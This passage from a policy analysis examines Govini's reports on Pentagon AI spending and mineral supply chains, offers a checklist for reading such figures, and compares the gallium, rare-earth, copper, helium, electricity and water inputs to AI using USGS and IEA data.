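The largest "AI" item is virtual reality, mainly for battle simulation and training. Govini said the leading sellers of these simulators were trying to add AI to them "if they have not already", so at least some of this money may have been spent on simulators with no AI. Excluding virtual reality, modelling and simulation, and the three kinds of advanced computing leaves about $1.16 billion, roughly 0.2 percent of the defence budget at the time. Readers who would include supercomputers because AI needs them can add them back, for a total of $1.41 billion.

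Govini's broad definition exaggerated the size of the Pentagon's AI effort, but spending on what most people would call AI also grew. Applying the growth rates in the table to each item in this narrower category gives a 2012 total of about $550 million, so spending more than doubled, at about 16 percent a year.

The growth rates for some of the other items mislead in a different way, by making a one-year jump look like steady growth. Govini gave advanced computing a growth rate of 11.6 percent a year, but all the growth came in 2017, when spending rose from $228.5 million to $424.9 million. Spending in 2016 was slightly less than the 2012 figure that the growth rate implies. The 2017 figure is also the least certain, because Govini estimated it from data available that October, only weeks after the fiscal year ended.

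The chart of big-data spending looks impossible to reconcile with the text, because a segment cannot grow more slowly than every one of its parts. The chart shows the four parts of the analytics segment growing by 4.1, 6.2, 7.5 and 7.9 percent a year, while the text gives 0.5 percent for the whole segment. The other two big-data segments have the same problem.

Whoever drew the chart almost certainly left out the minus signs. In the text, spending on data warehouses "decreased by 0.9 percent", but the chart shows 0.9 without a minus sign. If spending on data collection and intelligence exploitation (turning raw intelligence into something usable) also shrank, by 5.4 and 7.5 percent a year, all three segment totals come out right to the first decimal place. Spending on intelligence exploitation would then have fallen from about $1.2 billion to $832 million, while a reader of the chart would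 have thought it was growing quickly.

Mistakes like this persist because few people recalculate the figures. Govini also wrote that cloud spending had reached "$1.4 million", a thousandth of the true figure, and the trade publication C4ISRNET repeated it. Readers had reason to doubt the number, because the same article put total spending at more than $7 billion.

Other limits are clear from the report. Govini used only unclassified contracts, so the true total is probably higher. It also sometimes counted a broad contract under several categories, so adding up the category amounts counts some spending more than once. Nobody outside the firm can tell whether the missing contracts or the double counting has the larger effect.

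The 2017 report by Work and Govini's staff contains no figures for Chinese spending, which is its most serious limit as evidence of an arms race. It mentions China's 2017 AI plan, but that plan is not a budget.

### Other counts of the same spending

Govini's 2017 report put the Pentagon's AI spending that year at $2.44 billion, but the series the firm later supplied to Stanford HAI gives only $1.29 billion for the whole US government in 2017, rising to $3.28 billion in 2022. The new taxonomy drops the headings for virtual reality, supercomputing and quantum computing, and adds autonomy and "decision science". Even the figure for computer vision, a heading in both, fell from $492 million for one department to $430 million for the entire government. An analyst who compared the old figure for 2012 with the new one for 2017 would conclude that AI spending had barely changed in five years.

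Spending in the new series rose by about 20 percent a year. That is fast, but the series includes spending by civilian agencies, and grants made up 35 percent of the 2022 total.

Comparing two competing firms' figures provides a rough check. The market research firm Deltek counted $7.7 billion of federal AI spending from 2020 to 2022, up 36 percent over the period, according to ExecutiveGov's *Deltek Report*. Govini's figures for the same three years total $8.4 billion and also rise by 36 percent. The close agreement is encouraging, though both firms start from much the same public records.

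Bloomberg Government's figures fit Govini's less well. Bloomberg Law's *AI Contractors Eyeing Bigger Role Backed by Chips Bill Funds* (2022) reports that Bloomberg Government analysts expected $1.4 billion of government AI spending in fiscal 2022, less than half of Govini's figure. They put the market's growth from 2017 to 2021 at 225 percent, compared with 109 percent in Govini's series. Eight months later, Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Market Profile* (2023) reported spending of $8.4 billion over the previous four full fiscal years, an average of $2.1 billion a year. It also reported that spending nearly doubled between 2018 and 2022, which is close to the growth in Govini's series. All these sources show that spending rose quickly, but none of them establishes how large it was.

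The profile also puts the Defense Department's share of unclassified AI contracts since 2018 at 64 percent. If the share was the same in 2017, the Pentagon's total for that year under Govini's newer taxonomy would be about $0.8 billion, a third of the figure the firm published at the time.

Some of the most dramatic figures come from adding up the potential value of contracts. A contract usually has a ceiling, the most the government may spend if it uses every option. TIME reported a Brookings Institution count in which the potential value of federal AI contracts rose by almost 1,200 percent in a year, to $4.6 billion. The Pentagon's actual commitments rose far less, though they still nearly tripled, from $190 million to $557 million.

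The gap has since widened. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* puts the potential value of the Department of Defense's AI contracts at $90.7 billion, up 1,605 percent from 2024. By comparison, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts about $20.4 billion in all US AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. Somebody looking for an arms race could easily mistake a few very high contract ceilings for a military build-up.

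Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* also uses a simpler filter than Govini does, counting contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. That makes the count easy to repeat, but it misses a targeting system described as "image processing" and includes contracts that mention "AI" because the term had become fashionable. Part of any growth in the count therefore comes from wider use of the term.

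### The 2025 report on minerals

Govini's *From Rock to Rocket* (2025) covers five minerals whose export China had restricted: antimony, gallium, germanium, tungsten and tellurium. It barely discusses AI. Its examples are military hardware such as a destroyer's radar, the sight of the Javelin anti-tank missile and tank ammunition. The report is therefore evidence about military demand for minerals, not about an AI build-up.

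Govini's main figures are that 80,006 parts contain at least one of the minerals, that these parts go into 1,908 weapon systems (77.7 percent of the Pentagon's total), and that 88 percent of the supply chains involve China. Govini also found that prices of affected parts rose 5.2 percent after China banned exports of three of the minerals to the United States.

The difference between exposure and dependence is important. A weapon is exposed if one of its parts contains the mineral and a Chinese company appears somewhere in the supply chain. It is dependent if losing the Chinese supply would stop production or keep the weapon out of service, because there is no stockpile, substitute or other seller. Govini counted exposure. It wrote that the 1,908 systems were "potentially affected", which is fair, but in the next sentence called this a "dependence". Defense One (2025) then reported that the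 parts "now depend on these materials". This is true in the limited sense that a part designed around gallium needs gallium. It doesn't follow that the part needs Chinese gallium, or that the weapon would fail without the Chinese supply.

A weapon counts as affected if even one of its parts contains any of the five minerals. An aircraft carrier has so many parts that at least one very likely does. The measure also ignores quantity. A lens containing a gram of germanium and a shell containing several kilograms of tungsten each count as one part, and Govini doesn't say how many tonnes the Pentagon uses.

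The figure of 88 percent has a similar weakness, because a test for "at least one Chinese supplier" becomes easier to meet as chains get longer. Govini's scorecard for 2024 makes a rough illustration possible. Breaking Defense's *Nearly one in 10 ‘Tier 1’ subcontractors to defense primes are Chinese* (2025) worked out from it that 9.3 percent of tier 1 suppliers were Chinese. Suppose the share were the same at every tier and suppliers were drawn at random. The chance that a chain with *n* suppliers includes at least one Chinese company would be

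1 − (1 − 0.093)ⁿ

This gives 44 percent for six suppliers and 88 percent for 22. The count alone therefore doesn't show whether a figure of 88 percent comes from scattered, replaceable Chinese firms or from the real danger of China controlling a single stage almost completely, as it does with gallium refining.

Other firms' figures show how common exposure is. Altana, which also maps supply chains, counts 34,632 American defence "value chains" with upstream exposure to Mexico and 11,335 with exposure to Germany, but few people would conclude from this that the United States is dangerously dependent on Germany.

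#### Adding up the supply chains

*From Rock to Rocket* reports that "over 43,000" supply chains have some level of Chinese dependence. Two sentences later, it puts the share of "these supply chains" that China influences at 88 percent. The two statements can't both be right, because if all 43,000 depend on China to some degree, the share is 100 percent.

Govini's bar chart has ten bars, two for each mineral, one for chains with a Chinese supplier and one for chains without. The bars add up to 30,649, not 43,000. If the five largest bars are the ones with a Chinese supplier, they total 27,014 chains, or 88.1 percent of 30,649. The percentage therefore seems to be correct for the chart, and the figure of 43,000 seems to have come from somewhere else. Double counting would not explain the difference, because counting chains that carried two minerals twice would make the bars add up to more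 than the total, not less.

Govini's totals depend heavily on what the firm chooses to include. In December 2024, just after the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, its *Ark Analysis* counted more than 20,000 affected parts, over 1,000 weapon systems and 12,486 supply chains. A few months later, after adding two minerals to the list, the firm counted about 80,000 parts and 1,900 systems. The increase is plausible because tungsten, one of the additions, is used in so many things, but it does not mean that American weapons had become four times as vulnerable.

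#### Contracts, prices and antimony

Govini reports that since 2010 the number of contracts for parts containing the five minerals has risen by an average of 23.2 percent a year, while spending on them has risen by about 7 percent. Defense One led with the first figure as proof that demand had "surged". If both are compound rates, then over 14 years the number of contracts grew about 19-fold and spending 2.6-fold, so the average contract's value fell by more than 80 percent. The Pentagon may have been placing smaller orders more often. Spending is the better guide to demand, and growth of 7 percent a year, before adjusting for inflation, is too slow to call a surge.

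The price comparison is the best evidence in the report because it has a control group. Govini compared what the Pentagon paid for the same parts shortly before the ban and in the three months after it. Prices rose by 6.0 percent for parts with gallium, 4.5 percent for parts with antimony and 1.6 percent for parts with germanium. Govini puts the combined increase for the three at 5.2 percent, against 1.4 percent for all other parts. The ban therefore accounts for at most about 3.8 percentage points of the combined increase, and for germanium the difference is 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Govini gives no sample sizes or margins of error. A simple average of the three minerals is 4.0 percent, so the 5.2 percent must be a weighted average, and the firm does not explain the weights. Even so, it makes sense that prices rose more for parts with these minerals, and three months is a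 short time for a shortage to work through existing contracts and stocks.

*From Rock to Rocket* puts the antimony "available outside of China" at only 19 percent of what four weapon systems need. The figure appears to come from world market shares. China mines roughly 60 percent of the world's antimony, which leaves 40 percent. Nearly a third of the antimony first processed in other countries ends up in Chinese refineries, which leaves about 27 percent, and Chinese manufacturing reduces that to 19 percent. The result would then be a share of world supply, not of the Pentagon's needs. If the four systems used 1 percent of the world's antimony, the non-Chinese supply would cover them 19 times over, provided the Pentagon could outbid other buyers. Judging the danger requires knowing how many tonnes the weapons use.

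An estimate of harm is more useful than a count of parts. The US Geological Survey has estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the US $3.4 billion a year in lost output, according to The Deep Dive's *Pentagon Pours $150M Into Gallium Plant as China Restricts Exports*. That is around a hundredth of 1 percent of the economy, a much smaller loss than "78 percent of all weapons" suggests. It could still be serious for particular weapons, since a missile that lacks one component doesn't fly.

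#### One refinery

Govini exaggerated a remedy as well as the threat. Nyrstar wanted to extract germanium and gallium from the waste of its zinc refinery in Clarksville, Tennessee. *From Rock to Rocket* puts the plant's expected yearly output at 40 tons of gallium and 30 tons of germanium, and describes this as "nearly making up for" what China exported in 2022. China exported 94 tons of gallium and 43.7 tons of germanium that year, so the refinery would have replaced 69 percent of the germanium but less than half of the gallium (43 percent).

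Govini's report left out two qualifications from its source. VOA's *Tennessee Refinery Could Break Chinese Chokehold on Two Critical Minerals* said the plant would produce "up to" those amounts and make up for "much of" the exports. Nyrstar was also still looking for money to build the plant.

China's total exports are an odd measure to use, because the United States does not need to supply the whole world. The local news site Clarksville Now reported that the same output would cover 80 percent of American needs. Govini overstated its comparison and didn't use this better one, which would have made the refinery look more valuable.

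The plan has since changed. According to Project Blue's *From dependence to optionality*, Korea Zinc announced in December 2025 that it would buy the site and build a much larger smelter for about $7.4 billion. It would produce about 50 tonnes of gallium and 44 tonnes of germanium a year. That would equal China's 2022 germanium exports and about half its gallium exports, but the smelter would cost roughly 50 times as much as the plant Govini had in mind.

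### Commercial interest and better data

Govini sells software for finding weak points in supply chains, so it gains when officials worry about them. Its December 2024 note calls it "imperative" that the Pentagon be able to map its supply and ends with an invitation to contact the company. *From Rock to Rocket* recommends "advanced software and AI" for finding overlooked suppliers, which is what the firm offers. Michienzi reports that the Navy paid Govini $400 million in 2019 for data and analysis of defence spending and supply chains. Govini's clients also include contractors, private equity firms and hedge funds, all of which want to know which markets are growing. The 2017 report was written for them too, and names the contractors that win the most money in each category.

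This suggests where to look for mistakes, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. A firm is more likely to catch an error that makes its product seem unnecessary than one that makes it seem urgent, and several of Govini's errors make its product seem urgent. The missing minus signs made shrinking programmes look like growing ones, and the figure of 43,000 supply chains is 40 percent higher than the chart supports. Govini also quotes "Government Stockpile: None" from the Geological Survey's 2024 report on gallium, and says in a footnote that the 2025 edition changed this to "Not Available". The cloud figure that was a thousand times too small doesn't fit this pattern, and carelessness probably explains many of the other errors.

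Critics have interests too. Michienzi, a former Pentagon official, owns a defence consultancy and wants the department to replace much of this guesswork with a blockchain system where suppliers would share their own data.

The firms do have an advantage, because the government's own data are so poor. Defence officials told GAO that for the F-35, the programme on which they have worked hardest, they know the country of origin of less than 10 percent of the suppliers of components and raw materials for 30,000 parts. When the Defense Logistics Agency asked 63 suppliers directly, 37 agreed to help and five had given complete answers by the time of the audit. A government map of the supply chain for the MQ-9 Reaper drone covered three tiers and found suppliers mainly in the United States, with some in Europe. A separate study then found Chinese companies in lower tiers.

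An imperfect map can be useful in that situation. One weapon programme learned from a commercial tool that a supplier had new leadership with suspected foreign ties, and took steps to limit the risk. When the output is a list of companies to investigate, a false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time. The output becomes misleading when somebody adds up the unchecked list and publishes the total as a fact about national weakness.

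Govini's chief executive, Tara Murphy Dougherty, has been more careful on this point than some of the firm's publications. She told reporters she was not sure that removing China from the supply chain was the right goal, and that the task was to separate critical parts from the rest. Breaking Defense noted that the scorecard she was presenting does not try to make that distinction. She also called the data "unequivocal" that the United States was unprepared for a war with China. Counts of suppliers and patents can't support so broad a claim, because the outcome of a war also depends on stockpiles, tactics, allies and how long it lasts.

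### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles and might be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack. They called the supposed lead the "missile gap" and pressed for a crash programme to close it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* draws on the account of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation at the time. According to Ellsberg, the intelligence estimate of 1961 found that the Soviets had four such missiles, all at one site. The United States had about 40.

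Ellsberg's number may be too precise, since the declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. The correction was enormous either way, and it came late. Army and Navy analysts had doubted the missile gap, but officials had sidelined them. The Air Force, which would operate the new missiles, had favoured the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the gap in 1960, and his administration still ordered a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles after learning that there was no gap. By then the programme had contractors, bases and supporters in Congress.

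An error in an analytics firm's figures would work somewhat differently, because the firms mostly publish figures about the American side, which Chinese officers can also read. An officer who took the $7.4 billion of 2017 for spending on military AI would have believed in a programme more than six times the size of the narrow one, and might have asked for money to match it. In Washington, an inflated count of vulnerable weapons could justify new mines, stockpiles and export controls that Beijing would see as preparations for a conflict. Such errors could feed a security dilemma, although nobody has shown that either of Govini's reports did.

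This kind of mistake is easier to make with AI than it was with missiles. Analysts can eventually photograph a missile base from above, but they can't see how good a targeting model is that way. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, has warned that a country could fake AI advances fairly easily and that rivals might then spend heavily trying to copy something that does not work.

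Underestimates are also dangerous. The Pentagon learned about the Chinese magnets in the F-35 only because Lockheed Martin disclosed them, and production then stopped for months. An analyst who dismisses every alarming figure because of the missile gap will eventually dismiss a correct one.

### A checklist for the next figure

1. **Convert the increase to a yearly rate.** Divide the last value by the first, take the root for the number of years, and subtract 1. Then subtract inflation.
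2. **Read the list of what counts.** Take out the largest doubtful item and recalculate both the size and the growth. If the growth disappears, the definition was producing it.
3. **Add up the parts.** They should match the total, and the growth of the whole should lie between that of its slowest and fastest parts.
4. **Find out what kind of money it is.** A request, a contract ceiling, a commitment and a payment can differ by a factor of ten or more for the same programme.
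5. **Look at the individual years.** A growth rate between two endpoints can hide a fall followed by a jump, and the latest year is often an estimate.
6. **Never join two series without an overlapping year.** If both series cover the same year and disagree about it, the categories have changed.
7. **For supply chains, ask for tonnes and months.** The useful quantities are how much the weapons need, how much other countries could sell, how long stocks would last and how long it would take to qualify a substitute.
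8. **Open the source behind the source.** Words such as "up to", "potentially" and "much of" tend to drop out each time somebody repeats a claim.
9. **Compare it with a count by someone who sells something else.** Two firms that want the same customers and use the same contract records are not independent.
10. **Look for the rival's figure.** A series for one country can show a build-up. Evidence of a race needs a comparable series for the other country, and some sign that each government was responding to what the other did.

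## Finding out which natural resources AI competition depends on

Govini counted the American weapons that contain certain minerals, but did not measure how many tonnes of those minerals the weapons need. To judge dependence, an analyst needs to know how many tonnes are needed, who supplies them and how much of the demand comes from AI. Two organisations publish most of these figures. The US Geological Survey (USGS) issues a short data sheet on each mineral every year, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose members are mostly wealthy energy-importing countries, publishes an annual outlook for critical minerals.

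### Scarcity, slow supply and chokepoints

People who call a mineral "scarce" may mean any of three things. It may be geologically scarce, meaning the ground holds too little of it to meet demand at a price buyers would pay. There may be plenty in the ground, but mines and refineries take so long to build that supply falls short of demand for years. Or the world may produce enough, but the suppliers at a chokepoint can refuse to sell. More mines would relieve the second kind of scarcity but not a chokepoint in refining.

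Prices help to distinguish a global shortage from a chokepoint. When the whole world is short of a metal, buyers everywhere bid for the same supply and the price rises everywhere. A chokepoint makes the metal more expensive outside the supplier's country than inside it. According to the IEA, copper reached record prices in the period up to April 2026, which suggests a general shortage. Gallium and two heavy rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much, which points to a chokepoint.

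None of the materials below is close to running out. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) estimates that the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains more than 1 million tonnes of gallium, over 1,000 times annual output. Copper has the smallest supply relative to annual output. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) gives reserves of 980 million tonnes, which would last 43 years at the current rate of mining. But reserves include only what companies could profitably mine today, and identified resources are 50% larger.

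### How much of each input AI uses

| Input | Use in AI or weapons | Leading supplier, 2025 | Data centres' share of demand | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Radar, power electronics, lasers | China, 99% of primary output | 11% | None effective in many military uses |
| Germanium | Optical fibre, infrared sights | China, exact share unknown | No figure | Special glass in some infrared lenses |
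| Rare earths | Magnets in fans, disks, drones and missiles | China, 69% of mining and 85% of refining | 3% | Many, but usually less effective |
| Copper | Cables, transformers | Chile, 23% of mining; China, 48% of refining | 2% | Aluminium, optical fibre |
| Silicon | Chips | China, almost 80% | 2% | Gallium arsenide or germanium in some chips |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for growing silicon crystals | United States, share unpublished | No figure | Synthetic quartz, at a high price |
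| Helium | Cooling and inert atmospheres in chip factories | United States, 44% | No figure | None for extreme cold |
| Electricity | Running and cooling chips | Domestic power stations | 1.5% of world use in 2024 | None |
| Water | Cooling data centres, rinsing chips | Local utilities | Under 0.02% of US withdrawals | Dry cooling, which needs more electricity |

The mineral shares in the fourth column come from a 2025 IEA report quoted in *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, by The Oregon Group, an investment research firm. Each share is the amount new data centres are forecast to need in 2030, divided by total world use in 2024. World demand will probably be higher by 2030, so the true shares should be lower. The figures also cover all data centres, not only those used for AI. However, they could understate AI's needs, because the IEA made the forecast before technology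 companies stepped up their building and left out drones and missiles.

Even if the shares turn out twice as large, AI will account for only a small part of demand for every resource except gallium. Data centres will need about 512,000 tonnes of copper in 2030. The IEA expects copper supply to fall 25 percent short of demand in 2035, a gap more than ten times the size of the data centres' needs. Most of that shortage would remain even if every data centre were cancelled, because it comes from demand for power grids and electric cars.

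### Gallium and germanium

Refiners obtain most gallium as a by-product of processing bauxite for aluminium. Gallium makes up only about 50 parts per million of the ore, so nobody opens a bauxite mine to get it, and a higher gallium price does little to increase the supply of ore. A higher price can only lead more refiners to install the equipment that extracts the metal. Chinese refiners have installed it, and Schnebele estimates that they produced 900 tonnes in 2025, while Russia and Japan produced nine tonnes between them.

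Plants in Germany, Hungary, Kazakhstan and elsewhere that no longer produce gallium could make an estimated 100 tonnes a year. American manufacturers use 19 tonnes a year, and the country imports roughly another 53 in gallium arsenide wafers (thin discs from which factories make chips). In theory, the idle plants could meet all of American demand. But some have been idle for more than a decade, and to restart them, their owners would need to believe that cheap Chinese gallium was not about to return.

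A ban on exports to one country is hard to enforce when buyers in other countries can resell. China banned gallium exports to the United States from December 2024 to November 2025, yet American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11 to 25 tonnes, and the average price rose by about 30 percent. Even if all nine tonnes from Russia and Japan went to the United States, at least 16 tonnes must have come from Chinese refiners, mostly through third countries, or from old stocks and recycled scrap.

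The germanium ban did more damage. Tolcin (2026) reports in *Germanium* that American imports of the metal fell by 67 percent. Buyers partly made up for this by importing more germanium dioxide, but total germanium imports still fell by a quarter, from 32 to 24 tonnes. The average European price doubled to $4,100 per kilogram. One likely reason is that China cut its sales to everyone. Its reported exports of the metal fell from 36.7 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same period of 2025, which left less for third countries to resell.

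Germanium is used in the lenses of infrared weapon sights as well as in optical fibre. Chalcogenide glass can replace it in some of these lenses, and recyclers recover germanium from decommissioned military equipment. Gallium is harder to replace. Schnebele finds no effective substitutes for it in many of its uses in radar and other military electronics.

### Where the leverage lies in rare earths

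A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000 (100²), and a market with ten equal suppliers scores 1,000 (10 × 10²). American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The newest figures for China's shares of rare-earth mining and refining are closer together than the commonly quoted 60 percent and over 90 percent. Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, estimates that China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tonnes in 2025, or 69 percent. According to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), the top supplier's share of refining fell from over 90 percent in 2023 to 85 percent in 2025 because of new projects in the United States and more production in Malaysia. Another part of the IEA's outlook still gives over 90 percent.

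For mining, China contributes 69.4² to the total, the United States, Australia and Burma add 13.1², 7.4² and 5.7², and small producers bring it to about 5,100. For refining, China contributes 85² = 7,225 and the other 15 percent adds at most 15² = 225, so the total is between 7,225 and 7,450. With China's older shares of 60 percent for mining and 90 percent for refining, the totals would be at least 3,600 and 8,100.

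| Market, 2025 | Concentration index |
|---|---|
| Gallium, primary production | 9,800 |
| Rare earths, refining | 7,225–7,450 |
| Rare earths, mining | 5,100 |
| Helium, production | 3,200 |
| Copper, refining | 2,500 |
| Copper, mining | 1,050 |

By this measure rare-earth mining is already very concentrated, so the index alone doesn't explain why refining gives China more leverage. Other countries mine 31 percent of the ore but do only 15 percent of the refining. If both percentages apply to the same 390,000 tonnes, miners outside China produce about 120,000 tonnes, and refiners outside China can process about 59,000. The other half has to be sent to China or stored, and another mine in Australia would only increase that surplus.

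The United States has been in this position for years. It is the world's second-largest miner of rare earths and a net exporter of concentrate, the partly processed ore. Yet in 2025 net imports covered 67 percent of the rare-earth compounds and metals it used, down from more than 95 percent in 2021. American output of these products grew from 120 to 8,900 tonnes over those four years, so a determined country can build refineries.

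The IEA expects the top supplier's share of refining to fall to 70 percent by 2035 if planned refineries open on time. The index would then be between 4,900 and 5,800, about the same as for mining today. But refined material must still be made into magnets before it can be used in cooling fans or missiles. On current plans, mines outside the leading producer could supply nearly 50,000 tonnes in 2035 and refineries just under 40,000, while plants for metals, alloys and magnets could handle only about 18,000. Much of the leverage would then come from magnet-making.

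The index also gives every tonne the same weight, although neodymium oxide costs $73 per kilogram and cerium oxide less than $2. An embargo on cerium would inconvenience glass polishers, but one on dysprosium and terbium would be much more serious because they keep magnets working at high temperatures. The fivefold price gap suggests that buyers outside China find both hard to get.

Demand for magnet rare earths has doubled since 2015 and will grow by more than another 30 percent by 2030, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Data centres account for about 3 percent of rare-earth demand, so most of that growth has to come from cars, wind turbines and factory machinery rather than AI.

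### Copper, silicon, quartz and helium

Copper supply is slow to expand, but no single miner dominates it. The projected shortage for 2035 has narrowed from 30 to 25 percent as companies advance projects in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Zambia. Refining is more concentrated, with China holding a 48 percent share, but smelters elsewhere ran at less than 70 percent of capacity in 2025, so they could process more if China stopped exporting refined metal.

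Copper smelters may close because the benchmark fee that miners pay them to process ore fell to zero in 2026. Copper, zinc and lead smelters also recover minor metals, such as germanium and tellurium, from their waste, so a country that lets its smelters close also loses a source of these metals.

Raw silicon is barely a problem. Schnebele (2026), in *Silicon*, reports that China makes almost 80 percent of silicon materials, but resources are abundant and American buyers get most of their silicon metal from Brazil, Canada and Norway. The American price fell by about 21 percent in 2025, partly because of oversupply. Purifying silicon for chips is the difficult part, and it depends more on skill and equipment than on access to ore.

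Manufacturers make silicon crystals for chips by melting silicon in a crucible of extremely pure quartz. The purest natural quartz comes from Spruce Pine, North Carolina, where two companies process it, so the United States controls a chokepoint in chip production. The crucibles last only 300 to 400 hours, according to the venture capital firm Konvoy, so demand is constant. Goodin (2026) reports in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* that China's government announced large new deposits in April 2025, but that early tests found a purity of 99.995 to 99.998 percent. Spruce Pine's quartz exceeds 99.999 percent, so the Chinese quartz contains at least two to five times as much impurity.

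Helium is another input for which China is more exposed than the United States. Chip factories use it for cooling and to keep air away from silicon. The United States produces 81 million cubic metres a year and Qatar 63 million, out of a world total of about 190 million (Goodin, 2026, in *Helium and Rare Gases*). The United States is a net exporter. According to The Oregon Group, China imports about 85 percent of its helium, mainly from Russia and Qatar. In March 2026, war in the Middle East halted Qatar's main gas plant, which also produces its helium. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) mentions effects on chipmaking. A war can therefore disrupt the supplies of both AI powers even when neither is the target.

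### What a cut-off would cost

The USGS estimate that a Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the United States $3.4 billion comes from an economic model. The method, described in *Quantifying Potential Effects of China’s Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions*, works roughly as follows:

1. Remove some or all of China's net exports from the world market.
2. Calculate the new price at which supply and demand balance, and how much of each mineral people still buy.
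3. Use an optimisation routine and input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to turn the shortage into a loss of gross domestic product (GDP).

The second step depends on assumptions about how buyers and producers behave. If buyers can easily use less, or plants elsewhere restart quickly, the price rises less and the loss is smaller. The third step uses data on the economy from a past year. Detailed tables for 2021 were not yet public, so the data leave out data centres built since then. Such models also tend to assume that each industry uses a fixed mix of inputs, which is reasonable for the first months of a shortage but not after engineers have had time to redesign products.

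In 2025 the United States imported about $15 million of gallium metal and $66 million of germanium metal and dioxide, so the estimated loss is about 42 times the value of the imports. USGS (2024) described a total ban on exports, but the ban that China imposed a few weeks later applied only to the United States. The gallium figures show how much difference that makes, so the estimate is probably too high as a forecast for China's ban.

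The GDP figure may understate military harm. GDP counts a radar chip at its price, but a navy that needed the chip to repair its radars would value it more.

The IEA's best-known figure is nearly 2,000 times larger. It estimates that $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China would be at risk if China fully implemented the rare-earth controls it announced in October 2025 and then suspended for a year. This figure includes the full value of downstream products, such as whole cars that contain a few magnets. Like Govini's count of weapons, it measures exposure, and the actual loss would depend on how many factories stopped and for how long.

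### Is the mineral threat overstated?

Sceptics have made their case since at least 2014, when the political scientist Eugene Gholz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that China's hold over rare earths had weakened soon after the 2010 scare. Exporters got around the restrictions, buyers used less and new mines opened. American gallium imports in 2025 and the decline in China's share of refining fit that pattern.

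The materials are also cheap compared with the products that contain them. The IEA estimates that tripling rare-earth prices would raise the cost of a car by 0.1 percent. A company that pays tens of thousands of dollars for an AI processor is unlikely to cancel the order because the gallium in its power supply has become more expensive. Protecting against supply disruptions would also cost little compared with the more than $400 billion that five large technology companies invested in 2025. Stockpiling 11 high-risk materials would cost countries outside the dominant supplier less than $900 million net a year, and creating other sources of magnet rare earths would cost about $60 billion over ten years.

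But nobody has yet bought most of that insurance. Investment in critical minerals fell by 9 percent in 2025. Refineries outside the dominant country cost between 20 and 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run, so private investors have good reason to fear being undercut. Equipment is also an obstacle, since only one or two specialised firms supply what is needed to refine gallium to very high purity.

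Low prices also mean that the seller loses little revenue from an embargo. At the American import price, the world's entire 2025 production of gallium was worth about $520 million, a trivial sum for China to give up. New supply arrives too late for buyers who need it within a month. China's April 2025 restrictions on rare earths forced some carmakers to cut production or stop temporarily, even though rare earths make up less than 1 percent of a car's value.

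The sceptics are probably right about a ten-year contest and about data centres, which use little of these materials and can outbid most other buyers. Their case is weaker for the first year or so of a complete cut-off, especially for weapons that need gallium chips or heavy rare-earth magnets. During that period, a government's stockpiles matter more than its ore deposits.

### Electricity and water

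Countries trade very little electricity across oceans, so China can't embargo the American supply, and the United States can't add to its own by capturing a mine. Each country has to build power stations and transmission lines at home.

Data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, after five years in which their consumption grew by 12 percent a year, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). Their consumption grew by 17 percent in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects data centres to double their consumption by 2030, and AI-focused ones to triple theirs. On that forecast, data centres would use about 2.9 percent of the world's electricity in 2030 if total demand keeps growing by 3 percent a year.

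The American share is much higher. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* reports that data centres account for about 7 percent of the country's electricity demand, up from 4.4 percent in 2023, and for about half of its growth in 2025. Developers are waiting for grid connections, transformers and gas turbines. Many plan to burn gas on site instead, though satellite tracking shows that many of these projects are at an early stage. Developers have also signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, most of which have not been built.

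China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity much faster. In 2024 it added roughly 430 gigawatts, against about 50 in the United States. Most of China's additions were solar panels and wind turbines, which produce only a fraction of their rated output over a year, so the gap in usable power is smaller than the gap in capacity, but still large. Chinese developers have plenty of electricity but struggle to buy the best chips because of American export controls. American developers can buy the chips but may wait years for the electricity to run them.

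American data centres compete for power mainly with American households and factories. A faster Chinese build-out does not reduce the American power supply, except where both countries want the same imported turbines or transformers.

States that rely on imported fuel are somewhat exposed to supply disruptions. The United States produces more natural gas than it uses, but its reactors run mostly on foreign uranium. Three countries mine almost three quarters of the world's uranium, and the top three in conversion and enrichment have about 70 percent of capacity. China generates most of its electricity from domestic coal and renewables. Taiwan is the weak point for both the United States and China, because it makes the most advanced chips and imports nearly all its fuel.

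AI's water use is a local problem and doesn't give states a reason to compete with one another for water. Many data centres cool their chips by evaporating water, and chip factories need very pure water for rinsing. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023. The country withdraws that much from its rivers, lakes and wells in less than an hour and a half. A large data centre can still strain a dry town's water supply, but its owners can build elsewhere, reuse water or switch to dry cooling.

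### Do more resources make better AI?

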